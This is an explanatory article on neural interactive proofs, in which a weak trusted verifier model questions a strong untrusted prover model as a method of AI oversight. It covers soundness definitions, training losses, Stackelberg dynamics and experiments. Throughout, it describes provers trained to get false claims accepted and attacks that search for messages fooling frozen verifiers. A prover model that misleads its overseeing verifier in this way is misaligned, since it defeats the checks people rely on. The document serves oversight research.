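# Neural interactive proofs: training provers and verifiers to run single-prover and multi-prover protocols

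## Interactive proofs, and what changes when the agents are neural networks

In an interactive proof, a weak but trusted party, the verifier, decides whether a claim is true by exchanging messages with a strong but untrusted party, the prover. Theoretical computer scientists have studied such proofs since 1985. Their central finding is that a verifier that can ask questions, and can choose them at random, can check claims far beyond what it could work out alone. In a neural interactive proof, both parties are neural networks. They learn their roles, including what messages to send, by training under a protocol that fixes how many agents take part, who speaks when, and who sees which messages.

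The practical motive for this work is the oversight of AI systems. Suppose a large language model writes a program from a description in ordinary English. The program may contain a bug that the user would never notice. A smaller model might be easier to trust, but it could not have written the program and cannot reliably judge it unaided. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses this as its running example and asks whether the smaller model can reach a sound verdict on the code by questioning the larger one, which is best able to explain the code but whose claims cannot be taken on trust.

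### Completeness, soundness and validity

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) starts from the difference between a proof in a book and a proof in a classroom. The author of a book has to answer in advance every question a reader might raise, while a lecturer answers only the questions that students ask. In the paper's formal model, two machines read the same input and pass messages back and forth. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier can toss coins and must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The verifier has to rely only on the randomness of its own coins, whether or not the prover is honest and whatever kind of machine it is.

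Two error probabilities describe how well such a pair performs. $X$ is the set of all claims, and $S$ is the set of true ones. In the programming example, $X$ contains every combination of a description and a program, and $S$ contains the combinations in which the program matches the description.

- The completeness error $\epsilon_c$ is the largest probability, over claims in $S$, that the verifier rejects when the honest prover argues for the claim.
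- The soundness error $\epsilon_s$ is the largest probability, over claims outside $S$ and over all possible provers, that the verifier accepts.

A prover and verifier form a valid proof system if $\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s < 1$.

Requiring the two error probabilities to sum to less than 1 rules out verifiers that ignore whether a claim is true. A verifier that accepts every claim with probability 0.7, for example, rejects true claims with probability 0.3 and accepts false ones with probability 0.7, so its errors sum to exactly 1, as they would for any other fixed probability. A sum below 1 means that every true claim is more likely to be accepted than any false one. Repeating the protocol can widen this gap, provided the gap does not shrink too fast as claims get longer. Suppose a verifier rejects true claims with probability at most 0.3 and accepts false ones with probability at most 0.4.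 It runs the protocol 100 times with fresh randomness and accepts the claim if it is accepted in at least 55 runs. On average, a true claim is accepted in at least 70 runs and a false one in at most 40, and the chance of a wrong verdict is well below 1 percent in either case.

The definition treats true and false claims differently. For a true claim, it is enough that one honest prover can convince the verifier, but for a false claim the bound must hold against every strategy a prover could adopt, including ones nobody has thought of. This second requirement will be the hardest to meet through training. A proof system for one kind of claim also doesn't automatically provide one for the opposite claim, and the classic example of an interactive proof relies on this fact.

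### How to show that two graphs differ

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the verifier the renumbering to check line by line. To be convinced that they are not isomorphic, the verifier would apparently have to rule out every renumbering, and for graphs of twenty points there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ of them. Nobody knows of a short written certificate that proves non-isomorphism in general.

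Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson got around this in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* by letting the verifier ask a question. One round works as follows.

1. The verifier tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs and keeps the result secret.
2. It renumbers the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which of the two graphs it came from.
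4. The verifier compares the answer with its coin toss and rejects the claim if they disagree.

For example, suppose one graph is a triangle plus a loose point and the other is a chain of four points. Renumbering the points does not remove the triangle, so the prover can always tell the graphs apart and the completeness error is zero. Now suppose the prover falsely claims that two graphs differ, when both are chains of four points with different numberings. There are twelve distinct ways to number such a chain, and the random renumbering makes all twelve equally likely whichever graph the verifier started from. The graph the prover receives therefore gives no information about the coin toss, so even a prover with unlimited computing power answers correctly with probability 1/2.

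A cheating prover thus passes one round half the time, and twenty independent rounds with probability $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's own version sends all the renumbered graphs at once, one for each edge, so the soundness error shrinks exponentially as the graphs grow.

The verifier in this protocol does only simple work, shuffling numbers and comparing bits, and at the end it still cannot tell the two graphs apart on its own. It asks a question to which it already has the answer, and which a prover can answer reliably only if the claim is true. Much of the interest in the neural version is whether a network can find such questions by itself.

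The coin must stay secret here, because a prover that saw it could read off the answer. In 1985 László Babai studied a variant, the Arthur–Merlin game, in which the prover (Merlin) does see the coins of the verifier (Arthur). Goldreich and colleagues report that Goldwasser and Sipser later proved that an Arthur–Merlin game can handle any problem that a private-coin proof can, with two extra messages. Goldwasser and colleagues had believed that public coins would cover strictly fewer problems.

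### What interaction buys

Complexity theory measures a proof system's power by the class of problems it can handle. The baseline is NP, the class of problems whose true instances have a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Graph isomorphism is in NP because a renumbering of the vertices that turns one graph into the other is such a certificate.

Goldreich and colleagues point out that interaction with a deterministic verifier adds nothing to NP. The prover can predict every question, so it can write out the entire dialogue in advance as a certificate. According to EPFL's lecture notes *Computational Complexity*, requiring zero soundness error also limits the verifier to NP, because any accepting dialogue, including the coin tosses, would then be conclusive evidence that the prover could write down. Requiring zero completeness error does not reduce the verifier's reach. The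 extra power of interactive proofs therefore depends on allowing the verifier some chance of accepting a false claim.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a verifier that tosses coins and accepts a small risk of error can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A complete written strategy, with a reply to every line of play, could be too long for anyone to read.

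Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that using two provers extends interactive proofs to NEXP, the class of problems whose true instances have certificates that may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate during the questioning, so the verifier can check their answers against each other.

The gain from using two provers is proven, because NEXP is strictly larger than NP. The single-prover gain depends on PSPACE being larger than NP, which almost every complexity theorist expects but nobody has proved.

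### From a written verifier to a trained one

The verifier in the graph protocol is a short program, and the argument that it works is easy to follow. Neural interactive proofs replace this program with a neural network. Hammond and Adam-Day assume that the network learns how to interact with the prover from a set of claims labelled with the right answers. They also assume that the verifier cannot solve the problem alone, that a prover could, and that the two agents' objectives are not fully aligned. The protocol still fixes the channels and the order of turns, but the agents learn what to put in their messages through training.

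"Trusted" means less in this setting than it did in 1985. It means that training rewards the verifier for correct answers, which does not guarantee that the verifier gives them. Unlike the classical theory, this approach also requires someone to already know the right answers for a sample of claims, and to hope that what the verifier learns from that sample carries over to claims that nobody can label.

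Soundness changes even more, because its definition covers all possible provers, whereas a training run contains one prover, or a few, at successive stages of learning. If none of them finds a certain kind of misleading argument, the verifier gets no practice resisting it. A stronger prover, or one trained later against the finished verifier, may find that argument.

Testing can therefore show that a system is not valid, but not that it is valid. The soundness error is a maximum over all provers and all false claims, so a verifier's error rate on one false claim against one trained prover is only a lower bound on it (leaving aside sampling noise). An average over many claims is even weaker evidence. A verifier that always accepts one particular false claim in a thousand and gets the others right has an accuracy of 99.9 percent on false claims, but a soundness error of 1. Repetition reduces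 the soundness error in the graph protocol, but it does not help here because it only removes errors that come from unlucky coin tosses, and a network that systematically misreads a program will misread it each time.

With neural networks, then, a measurement replaces the guarantee. Hammond and Adam-Day write that their methods are inspired by strong theorems but do not have the same strength when applied to machine-learning systems, and that nobody should read the work in its current form as guaranteeing safety.

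The more recent *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) also distinguishes the classical verifier, which executes every check exactly, from model-based checkers, which people usually judge by their average performance. A good average can hide systematic failures that a prover could exploit. In the paper's proposal, a human verifier questions a language model, and the guarantee holds against every prover strategy because it counts only checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim. If a conference schedule must meet $J$ requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement picked at random exposes the fault with probability at least $1/J$, whatever the model says. The paper's bounds also allow for mistakes by the human. Someone has to supply the probability for each new application, which is easy for a schedule, but it is not clear where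 the number would come from when the question is whether a program does what a customer asked for.

### Why learn the protocol at all

Despite these losses, Hammond and Adam-Day see a reason to train the verifier rather than write it by hand: many tasks have no formal specification. The graph protocol depends on an exact definition of isomorphism, which guarantees that renumbering a graph's vertices produces an isomorphic graph. A request for a program, however, is written in ordinary language and relies on much unstated knowledge about the world. Hammond and Adam-Day assume that translating it into a specification that standard verification tools could use is impractical or impossible. Without a specification, nobody can write the verifier's checks, but it may still be possible to collect examples of programs that do and do not satisfy their descriptions, and to train the verifier on them.

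In their 2024 work on self-proving models, Noga Amit and colleagues train only the prover, which learns to demonstrate to a fixed, hand-written verifier that its outputs are correct. This preserves soundness against every prover, a great advantage when someone can write such a verifier. The case for a learned protocol is therefore strongest for tasks where no one can. Hammond and Adam-Day hypothesize that these ideas will scale best to real systems if the verifier can learn the protocol, but their theorems do not establish this, so it has to be tested experimentally.

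### From 1985 to the current protocols

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined interactive proofs in 1985. Michael Ben-Or and colleagues added a second prover in 1988, and the results on PSPACE and NEXP followed within a few years. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an AI safety method, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games between neural networks, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. They tested these games only on small models and small problems. The Merlin–Arthur classifier, published by Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues in 2024, takes its name from Babai's characters. Its verifier classifies an input from a single feature without knowing whether a helpful or a hostile prover sent it.

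In December 2024, Hammond and Adam-Day described the earlier protocols as special cases of one kind of game and added four of their own. In two of these, a verifier questions either one prover or two. The other two are versions of these that train the prover to reveal nothing beyond the answer, a property known as zero knowledge. They presented the paper, *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025), at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2025.

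The table lists the seven protocols with the complexity classes that Hammond and Adam-Day assign to them. Two rounds means one message from a prover followed by the verifier's decision; $T$ means a longer exchange. The class MA is NP with a verifier that may use randomness when checking the certificate. The three verifiers in the zero-knowledge protocols are the one that decides and two auxiliary agents that test how much the prover reveals.

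| Protocol | Label | Provers | Verifiers | Rounds | Complexity class | Zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-message protocol | adp | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP | no |
| Debate | debate | 2 | 1 | $T$ | PSPACE | no |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | mac | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA | no |
| Single-prover questioning | nip | 1 | 1 | $T$ | PSPACE | no |
| Two-prover cross-examination | mnip | 2 | 1 | $T$ | NEXP | no |
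| Zero-knowledge questioning, one prover | zk-nip | 1 | 3 | $T$ | PSPACE | yes |
| Zero-knowledge questioning, two provers | zk-mnip | 2 | 3 | $T$ | NEXP | yes |

The complexity column describes what idealised agents could verify, so it does not rank trained systems. The classes assume provers with unlimited computing power and verifiers that can carry out any polynomial-time randomised procedure without error. They also assume that the agents play an equilibrium of the game, which training may never reach. The classes describe how a protocol's power grows with input length, whereas a network has a fixed size and reads inputs of limited length. The entry NEXP for cross-examination means that some ideal verifier could use two isolated provers to check a very large class of claims. It does not show whether a particular language model would get more program checks right with two provers than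 with one. Hammond and Adam-Day list as future work a theory of how the abilities of learning agents, and the data available to them, affect what a weak agent can verify.

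## The losses that are meant to make a trained game a proof system

The complexity classes assigned to the seven protocols assume that the agents play an equilibrium of the game. Which strategies form an equilibrium depends on the losses, the quantities each agent is trained to minimize. Ideally, the equilibria would be exactly the valid proof systems. The losses in the original one-message game achieve this only if error-free verification is possible. Hammond and Adam-Day replaced them with worst-case losses, which fit the definition of validity better but are much harder to train on.

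### Average losses in the one-message protocol

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, built both losses from the probability that the verifier assigns to an answer. Let $x$ be the claim, $y$ the correct answer (1 for true, 0 for false) and $m$ the prover's message, and let $v(y \mid x, m)$ be the probability that the verifier gives answer $y$. The losses are

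$$\mathcal{L}^v = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln v(y \mid x, m)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}^p = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln v(1 \mid x, m)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over claims drawn from the training distribution. The negative logarithm is 0 for a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. It is about 0.1 at 0.9, 0.7 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01.

The verifier lowers its loss by putting more probability on the correct answer. The prover lowers its loss by getting the verifier to put more probability on "true", whether or not the claim is true. The two losses are identical on true claims, so the agents cooperate, but on false claims the agents are opponents.

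The weakness is that the loss is averaged over claims. Suppose one true claim comes up once in 10,000 draws, and the verifier accepts it with probability only 0.01. That claim adds about 0.0005 to the verifier's loss. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 98 to 99 percent on all the other claims lowers the loss by about 0.01, about twenty times as much as fixing the rare claim would. A network of limited capacity will therefore tend to improve on the common claims rather than the rare one. The completeness error depends only on the worst true claim, so it stays at 0.99.

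### Why the verifier should commit first

The outcome also depends on who commits to a strategy first. In a Nash equilibrium, neither agent can lower its loss by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy knowing that the follower will then play its best reply.

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in when the prover and verifier commit to their strategies and when the claim appears. If the verifier sees the claim before choosing a strategy, it can choose the constant strategy that is right for that claim, and no protocol emerges. If the prover commits first, the verifier will exploit any pattern in its messages that reveals the answer, so the prover does best to send messages that reveal nothing. If both commit at once, before the claim appears, an error-free protocol is a Nash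 equilibrium, but the outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover is one too, because neither agent can establish a protocol by changing only its own strategy.

The equilibria are exactly the error-free protocols only when the verifier commits first and the claim appears afterwards. This order also suits the soundness requirement, because a verifier that commits first must account for the most damaging reply.

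The proof assumes that there is a verifier that answers every claim correctly when paired with the right prover, and that no prover can make it accept a false claim. Under this assumption, averaging the losses does no harm, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every one of them is zero. A verifier with zero average loss therefore has no rare failures. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) also uses averaged losses, in a newer game where a "translator" model rewrites another model's solution so that a verifier can check it. The proof of its equilibrium theorem also assumes a perfect verifier, one that classifies every solution correctly. This assumption is awkward because such a verifier would not need the rewriting.

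### A valid system that the prover leaves

Average and worst-case losses can disagree as soon as some error is unavoidable. Hammond and Adam-Day show this with a game that has four claims, numbered 0 to 3, of which the odd ones are true. Claims 0, 1 and 2 each occur with probability $a$, which is less than 1/3, and claim 3 occurs with probability $1-3a$. The prover has three strategies:

- parity: send 0 for an even claim and 1 for an odd one;
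- folding: send 0, 1, 2 and 1 for claims 0, 1, 2 and 3;
- copying: send the number of the claim.

The verifier chooses at random among fixed rules. In the relevant mixture of rules, it accepts message 0 with probability 3/8, message 1 with probability 1, message 2 with probability 5/8, and message 3 with probability 0.

| Claim | Correct verdict | Parity: message | Parity: chance of acceptance | Folding: message | Folding: chance of acceptance |
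|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reject | 0 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 1 | accept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | reject | 0 | 3/8 | 2 | 5/8 |
| 3 | accept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the parity prover, the verifier accepts every true claim, so the completeness error is 0. None of the three strategies gets a false claim accepted with probability above 5/8, so the soundness error is 5/8. The errors add up to less than 1, so the system is valid, but only because the prover is limited to these three strategies. A prover that could send message 1 for a false claim would always get the claim accepted.

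Under the averaged loss, the parity prover has a loss of $a\ln(8/3)$ on each of the two false claims, or $a\ln(64/9) \approx 1.96a$ in total. Switching to folding makes the verifier more likely to accept claim 2 and lowers the total loss to $a\ln(64/15) \approx 1.45a$. The prover therefore has a reason to switch, so the valid system is not an equilibrium. This does little harm here, because the folding prover and the same verifier also form a valid system, with the same errors of 0 and 5/8. But it shows that looking for equilibria of the averaged game is not the same as looking for valid systems.

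Hammond and Adam-Day also claim the converse, that an equilibrium of this game can be invalid. But the pair they offer as an example does not appear to be an equilibrium, because its copying prover would get a lower loss by folding.

### Worst-case losses in the questioning protocol

For their single-prover questioning protocol, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the average with a maximum. Let $\ell(x)$ be the probability that the verifier gives the wrong verdict on claim $x$, given the strategies of both agents. The losses are

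$$\mathcal{L}^p = \max_{x \text{ true}} \ell(x) - \max_{x \text{ false}} \ell(x), \qquad \mathcal{L}^v = \max_{x \text{ true}} \ell(x) + \max_{x \text{ false}} \ell(x).$$

The first term in each loss is the completeness error, which is the error on the hardest true claim, and both agents are trained to reduce it. The second term is the error on the false claim with which the current prover most often fools the verifier. It has opposite signs in the two losses, so the prover is trained to raise it and the verifier to lower it. The verifier's loss is the sum of the two terms. When the prover is the most deceptive one possible, this is the sum that must be below 1 in a valid proof system. Because both terms measure the worst case, a claim that comes up once in 10,000 draws now counts as much as any other.

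Changing the losses does not by itself stop the parity prover from changing its strategy. In the four-claim game its worst-case loss is $0 - 3/8$, and folding would lower that to $0 - 5/8$. Hammond and Adam-Day get round this in Theorem 8 by using approximate equilibria, in which an agent's loss may exceed its lowest achievable loss by up to some tolerance. They prove that, if a valid proof system exists, a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier as leader. They also prove a similar result for two isolated provers and a one-directional version for the zero-knowledge protocol.

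The strength of this result depends on the size of the tolerances. The prover's tolerance is 1 minus the lowest total error that any valid system achieves. In the four-claim game, mixing the verifier's rules differently brings the total error down to 1/2, so the tolerance is at least 1/2. A possible gain of 1/4 therefore does not disqualify the parity prover. If the best system has a total error of 0.1, the tolerance is 0.9, on a loss that only ranges from −1 to 1.

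Suppose that best system has a completeness error and a soundness error of 0.05 each. If the prover then withholds its help on one true claim, and the verifier rejects that claim with probability 0.9, the prover could lower its loss by 0.85 by helping again. The theorem still counts this as an approximate best reply, and the system is still valid because its two errors, 0.9 and 0.05, add up to less than 1. The better the best available system is, the more slack the theorem allows. Hammond and Adam-Day set the verifier's tolerance in a similar way, so that being within it amounts to having a loss below 1. The theorem therefore comes close to restating the definition of validity in the language of games. It usefully confirms that these losses have the right targets, but it does not show that training will reach one of them.

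### Getting from the average to the worst case

A training run uses a finite sample of claims, and standard methods minimise the average error on it. Hammond and Adam-Day's Proposition 9 gives two conditions under which this also limits the worst-case error. First, the worst error in a large enough sample must be close to the worst error over all claims, for every strategy the agents might adopt. Second, the strategy with the lowest average error on the sample must have a worst error there within some amount $\rho$ of the lowest attainable. With high probability, that strategy's worst-case error over all claims is then within about $\rho$ of the best possible.

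The paper gives a smooth problem as an example that meets the conditions. The verifier's error may change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs (the Lipschitz condition), and a finite number of small balls must cover the input space. Once the sample contains a point in every ball, every input is close to a tested one, so its error can't be much higher than the error at that tested input.

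If the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, $L$ is 10 and the allowed discrepancy is 0.1, then 100 balls cover the space, and about 920 samples include at least one point in every ball with 99 percent confidence. If each input consists of ten such numbers, with distance measured by the largest difference between coordinates, the argument needs $10^{20}$ balls and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ samples.

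The requirement is even harder to meet for program checking. In Hammond and Adam-Day's dataset, a correct program and its buggy version differ by a median of seven single-character edits. A verifier that accepts everything has an error of 0 on the correct program and 1 on the buggy one, so $L$ is at least 1/7 per edit. For a discrepancy of 0.1, each ball then has a radius of at most 0.35 edits and contains only one program, so the sample would have to include every program.

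The quantity $\rho$ is small only if hard inputs are common. If 1 percent of inputs have an error within 0.05 of the worst, the formula gives about 0.99 times the worst-case error, which guarantees almost nothing. Hammond and Adam-Day offer the proposition only to indicate the kind of problem where low average error might be enough, and they call worst-case optimisation inherently intractable for extremely complex real-world problems.

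The other route adds an adversary that looks for hard inputs. It picks one true and one false claim, and its loss falls as the verifier's errors on them rise. The prover's and verifier's losses use the errors on these two claims instead of the maxima, but are otherwise the same. Proposition 10 shows that the approximate equilibria stay the same, provided the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last.

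The adversary must be able to produce any claim, and someone must know the right answer to each one. Test cases can often supply the answer for a competition programming problem, but a person may have to supply it for a loosely worded request to write software. A trained adversary may also miss the worst input, because it is only as thorough as its training. Soundness already has this problem with trained provers.

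### Training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium

Even with the right losses, ordinary training can converge to the wrong solution, because it updates each agent as if the other were fixed. Suppose the verifier controls a single number $v$ and the prover a single number $p$, with losses $\mathcal{L}^p = \frac{1}{2}(p-v)^2$ and $\mathcal{L}^v = (v-2)^2 + p^2$. The prover minimises its loss by setting $p = v$. If the verifier treats $p$ as fixed, it moves to $v = 2$, the prover follows, and the verifier ends with a loss of 4. If the verifier instead accounts for the prover's response, it minimises $(v-2)^2 + v^2$, which gives $v = 1$ and a loss of 2.

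Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give an update rule for a leader of the second kind. The follower takes ordinary gradient steps and learns faster than the leader, so that it stays close to its best reply. The leader's gradient includes an extra term for how that reply will change. With the verifier as leader, and $\theta^v$ and $\theta^p$ as the two networks' weights, the verifier's update is

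$$\theta^v \leftarrow \theta^v - \alpha^v\left(\nabla_v \mathcal{L}^v - \nabla_p \mathcal{L}^v \left(\nabla_p^2 \mathcal{L}^p\right)^{-1} \nabla_{pv}\mathcal{L}^p\right).$$

Here $\alpha^v$ is the verifier's learning rate. In the extra term, read from right to left, $\nabla_{pv}\mathcal{L}^p$ measures how the prover's gradient shifts when the verifier's weights change. The inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the prover's loss) converts this shift into a change in the prover's best reply, and $\nabla_p \mathcal{L}^v$ measures how that change affects the verifier's loss. In the example, the bracket becomes $2(v-2) + 2p$, which is zero at $v = p = 1$, as expected.

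Outside zero-sum games, a faster prover is not enough without the extra term. In the example, a verifier that follows only its own gradient ends at $v = 2$ however quickly the prover copies it. In zero-sum games the term drops out, because $\nabla_p\mathcal{L}^v$ is zero at the prover's best reply. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) shows that a finite ratio of learning rates can make Stackelberg equilibria stable in these games, so the follower does not have to be infinitely faster. The one-message game and the questioning protocol are not zero-sum, because the prover and verifier have a common interest in true claims.

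Fiez and colleagues prove convergence only locally, for agents that start close enough to a stable equilibrium. The amount of computation is also a problem. For a prover with a billion weights, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries, and Hammond and Adam-Day describe the calculation as intractable for large provers.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* mentions a substitute that needs less computation, taken from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA, 2017). The verifier predicts the prover's next gradient step, rather than where the prover will end up, and tries to steer that step. In the formula, the prover's learning rate replaces the inverse Hessian. With a learning rate of 0.1, the verifier in the example settles at about $v = 1.8$ with a loss of 3.3, so this method captures only part of the benefit.

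LOLA can also fail to converge. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) explains that LOLA's updates can push agents away from a Nash equilibrium they have reached, because each agent keeps trying to influence an opponent that has no reason to change its strategy. Combining LOLA with an older method, in which an agent anticipates the opponent's next update without trying to influence it, restores local convergence.

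Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that their experiments used none of these techniques. They trained the graph networks with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that updates each agent separately, and the language models by expert iteration. Anil and colleagues aimed for Nash equilibria because the Stackelberg gradients took too much computation. In one of their tasks they updated the verifier five times for every prover update, so the leader learned faster than the follower, the reverse of what the theory recommends. Kim and Lee come somewhat closer to the theory, since in each round they train new translators against a fixed verifier, and then a new verifier on the output of all the translators so far. But their verifier still learns from past replies and doesn't anticipate the next one. A good result in any of these experiments is therefore evidence about a protocol under ordinary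 training, but doesn't show that the agents reached the equilibrium in the theorems.

Anil and colleagues partially checked for this by freezing the trained verifier, then either training the prover further or optimising the messages directly to win acceptance. A verifier at the right equilibrium should withstand both. In a task where the verifier could see only part of an image and relied on the prover to tell it where to look, precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) was 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. For a verifier trained only with a helpful prover, it was 0 in both tests. Anil and colleagues caution that misleading proofs might still exist but be hard to find.

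### What a valid system gains from repetition

A verifier with a completeness error of 0.2 and a soundness error of 0.6 is valid, even though it may accept a false claim more than half the time. Repetition can still make its verdicts reliable if the verifier combines the runs using a suitable rule.

The obvious rule is to accept a claim only if every run accepts it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which one language model questions another, gives the standard bound for repeated rounds: if a false claim passes each round with probability at most $q$, it passes all $T$ rounds with probability at most $q^T$. With $q = 0.6$, ten runs reduce the probability of accepting a false claim to at most 0.6 percent. But a true claim that passes each run with probability 0.8 passes all ten only 11 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in human review, where each further check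 gives a true claim another chance to fail.

The verifier can avoid this by setting a threshold between the two acceptance rates. True claims pass at least 80 percent of runs on average and false ones at most 60 percent, so it can require 70 percent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the share of accepted runs falls on the wrong side of the threshold after $n$ independent runs is at most $e^{-0.02n}$. About 230 runs reduce this to 1 percent for both true and false claims. In general, if the two errors sum to $1-g$ and the threshold is halfway between the acceptance rates, reducing each error to $\eta$ takes about $2\ln(1/\eta)/g^2$ runs. A barely valid system with errors of 0.9 and 0.05 would need almost 3,700 runs to reduce each error to 1 percent.

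The calculation requires the error bounds to hold for each claim separately, but training does not ensure this for a learned verifier. If the verifier misjudges a claim in every run, repeating the protocol does not correct the error. *Trust but Verify* notes that a language model near the limit of its competence may miss flawed arguments or reject sound ones, so it does not claim formal soundness.

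Repetition can make errors more likely. Suppose a trained verifier accepts some false claim in 75 percent of runs. If the protocol is run 230 times and the claim is accepted when at least 70 percent of runs accept it, the chance of accepting it rises to about 96 percent.

Hammond and Adam-Day's code-checking results show that trained verifiers do make such consistent errors. They sampled ten rollouts for each program and found that a verifier trained without a prover tended to be right every time on some programs and wrong every time on others. Verifiers trained with provers mostly kept their initial spread of accuracies. This leaves more room for repetition to reduce errors, but repetition helps only on programs where the verifier's acceptance rate falls on the right side of the threshold.

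## One prover: a single message or a series of questions

Repeated runs remove errors that come from chance, but a verifier that misjudges a claim every time needs different evidence. The protocol determines what evidence it can get. With a single prover, the verifier either gives its verdict after one message or asks questions first.

### One message, then a verdict

In the one-message protocol (adp), both agents see the claim, the prover sends a message, and the verifier accepts or rejects. The verifier can't ask for clarification or other evidence, or delay its decision. *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser and Sipser, 1986) similarly describes the verifier behind the class NP as one that can't toss coins or speak and can only listen and check.

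A single message is enough when the evidence is short and the verifier can check it unaided. For example, a prover can show that a program crashes on some input by naming the input, and the verifier can run the program to check. But no single input can prove that the program works on every input, so the verifier has to judge an argument that it had no part in choosing.

Anil and colleagues trained the one-message protocol on two small tasks. In the Binary Erasure Channel task, the claim is that a hidden bit is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message, one of 16 tokens. The prover can send token 1 only if the bit is 1, token 0 only if it is 0, and the other tokens in either case. The verifier should therefore accept only token 1, since no other token proves that the bit is 1. It learned this rule after about 400 training iterations. Anil and colleagues also studied a version without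 neural networks, in which training adjusts the probabilities directly. They proved that ordinary gradient descent reaches the same rule in this version when both agents learn together at suitable rates. If the prover commits to a strategy first, gradient descent leads it to send only the tokens allowed for either bit.

The other task, FindThePlus, uses images of 10 by 10 pixels in two colours. Each image contains one plus sign, three pixels wide, and the claim is that the plus is blue. The prover sends a list of 32 numbers, which the verifier uses to decide where to place the four small windows through which it looks at the image. Nobody told the agents what the numbers should mean, but the agents learned to use them to encode a position. When the plus was blue, the prover sent its location. When it was red, the prover sent the location of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and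 the verifier looked there and rejected the claim.

In Anil and colleagues' results for attacks on the frozen verifiers, the tables label one figure precision, while the captions call it specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. Specificity fits the results better. For a verifier trained only with a helpful prover, the tables give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0, which is impossible because a verifier with a recall of 1 accepts every true claim. Read as specificity, the 0 means that this verifier accepted every false claim as well. The figure of 0.99 for the FindThePlus verifier under direct attack then means that about one false claim in a hundred got through. That is the best result from four training runs, taken at the checkpoint that resisted the attack best because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. The experiment shows that training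 can find a robust protocol, but not how often it does.

In both tasks the verifier needs only one message, because the message either cannot be forged or points to a place that the verifier can inspect. Anil and colleagues left longer exchanges to future work, but pointed out that the message could instead contain the weights of a network that answers any number of questions from the verifier. The prover would then have to fit its abilities into a network small enough for the weak verifier to run, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the prover is much stronger.

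### Questions before the verdict

The single-prover questioning protocol (nip) gives the verifier a voice. One run goes as follows.

1. Both agents see the claim.
2. The verifier either sends a question or gives its verdict, which ends the run.
3. If it sent a question, the prover replies, and the run returns to step 2.

Both agents see every earlier message. The verifier decides when to stop, although in practice there is usually a limit on the number of questions. Depending on the task, a question can be a sentence or just the name of a point in a graph.

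The term "adaptive questioning", often used for such an exchange, combines three features that can occur separately: the exchange has several rounds, the prover can't predict the questions, and later questions depend on earlier answers. An interviewer who reads ten questions from a published list has only the first. An examiner who draws ten questions from a hat adds unpredictability but doesn't react to the answers. A lawyer who follows up each answer in a way that every witness can foresee reacts to the answers but is predictable.

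In theory, a series of questions can prove more than a single long message only if the prover cannot predict the questions, and this applies to follow-up questions too. Random questions meet this condition, and they work even if the verifier ignores the answers until it gives its verdict.

This follows from Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem that public coins are as powerful as secret ones. In the converted protocol, the verifier sends only coin tosses. It could make them all before the exchange begins, as long as it reveals each one only when its turn comes. Sudan and Glasser (2007), in *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory*, present a version of the conversion that also removes the completeness error, so the verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover.

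### How random questions replace clever ones

For example, when a prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic, the verifier's usual question depends on a secret coin toss. The conversion to public coins therefore replaces it with a question about the size of a set.

A prover can show that two graphs are not isomorphic by convincing the verifier that a certain list is long. For two graphs with four points each, the list contains every renumbered copy of either graph, paired with every renumbering that leaves that copy unchanged. The pairing compensates for symmetry, so each graph contributes exactly 24 items, the number of ways to order four points. The list has 24 items if the graphs are isomorphic, because both contribute the same ones, and 48 if they are not.

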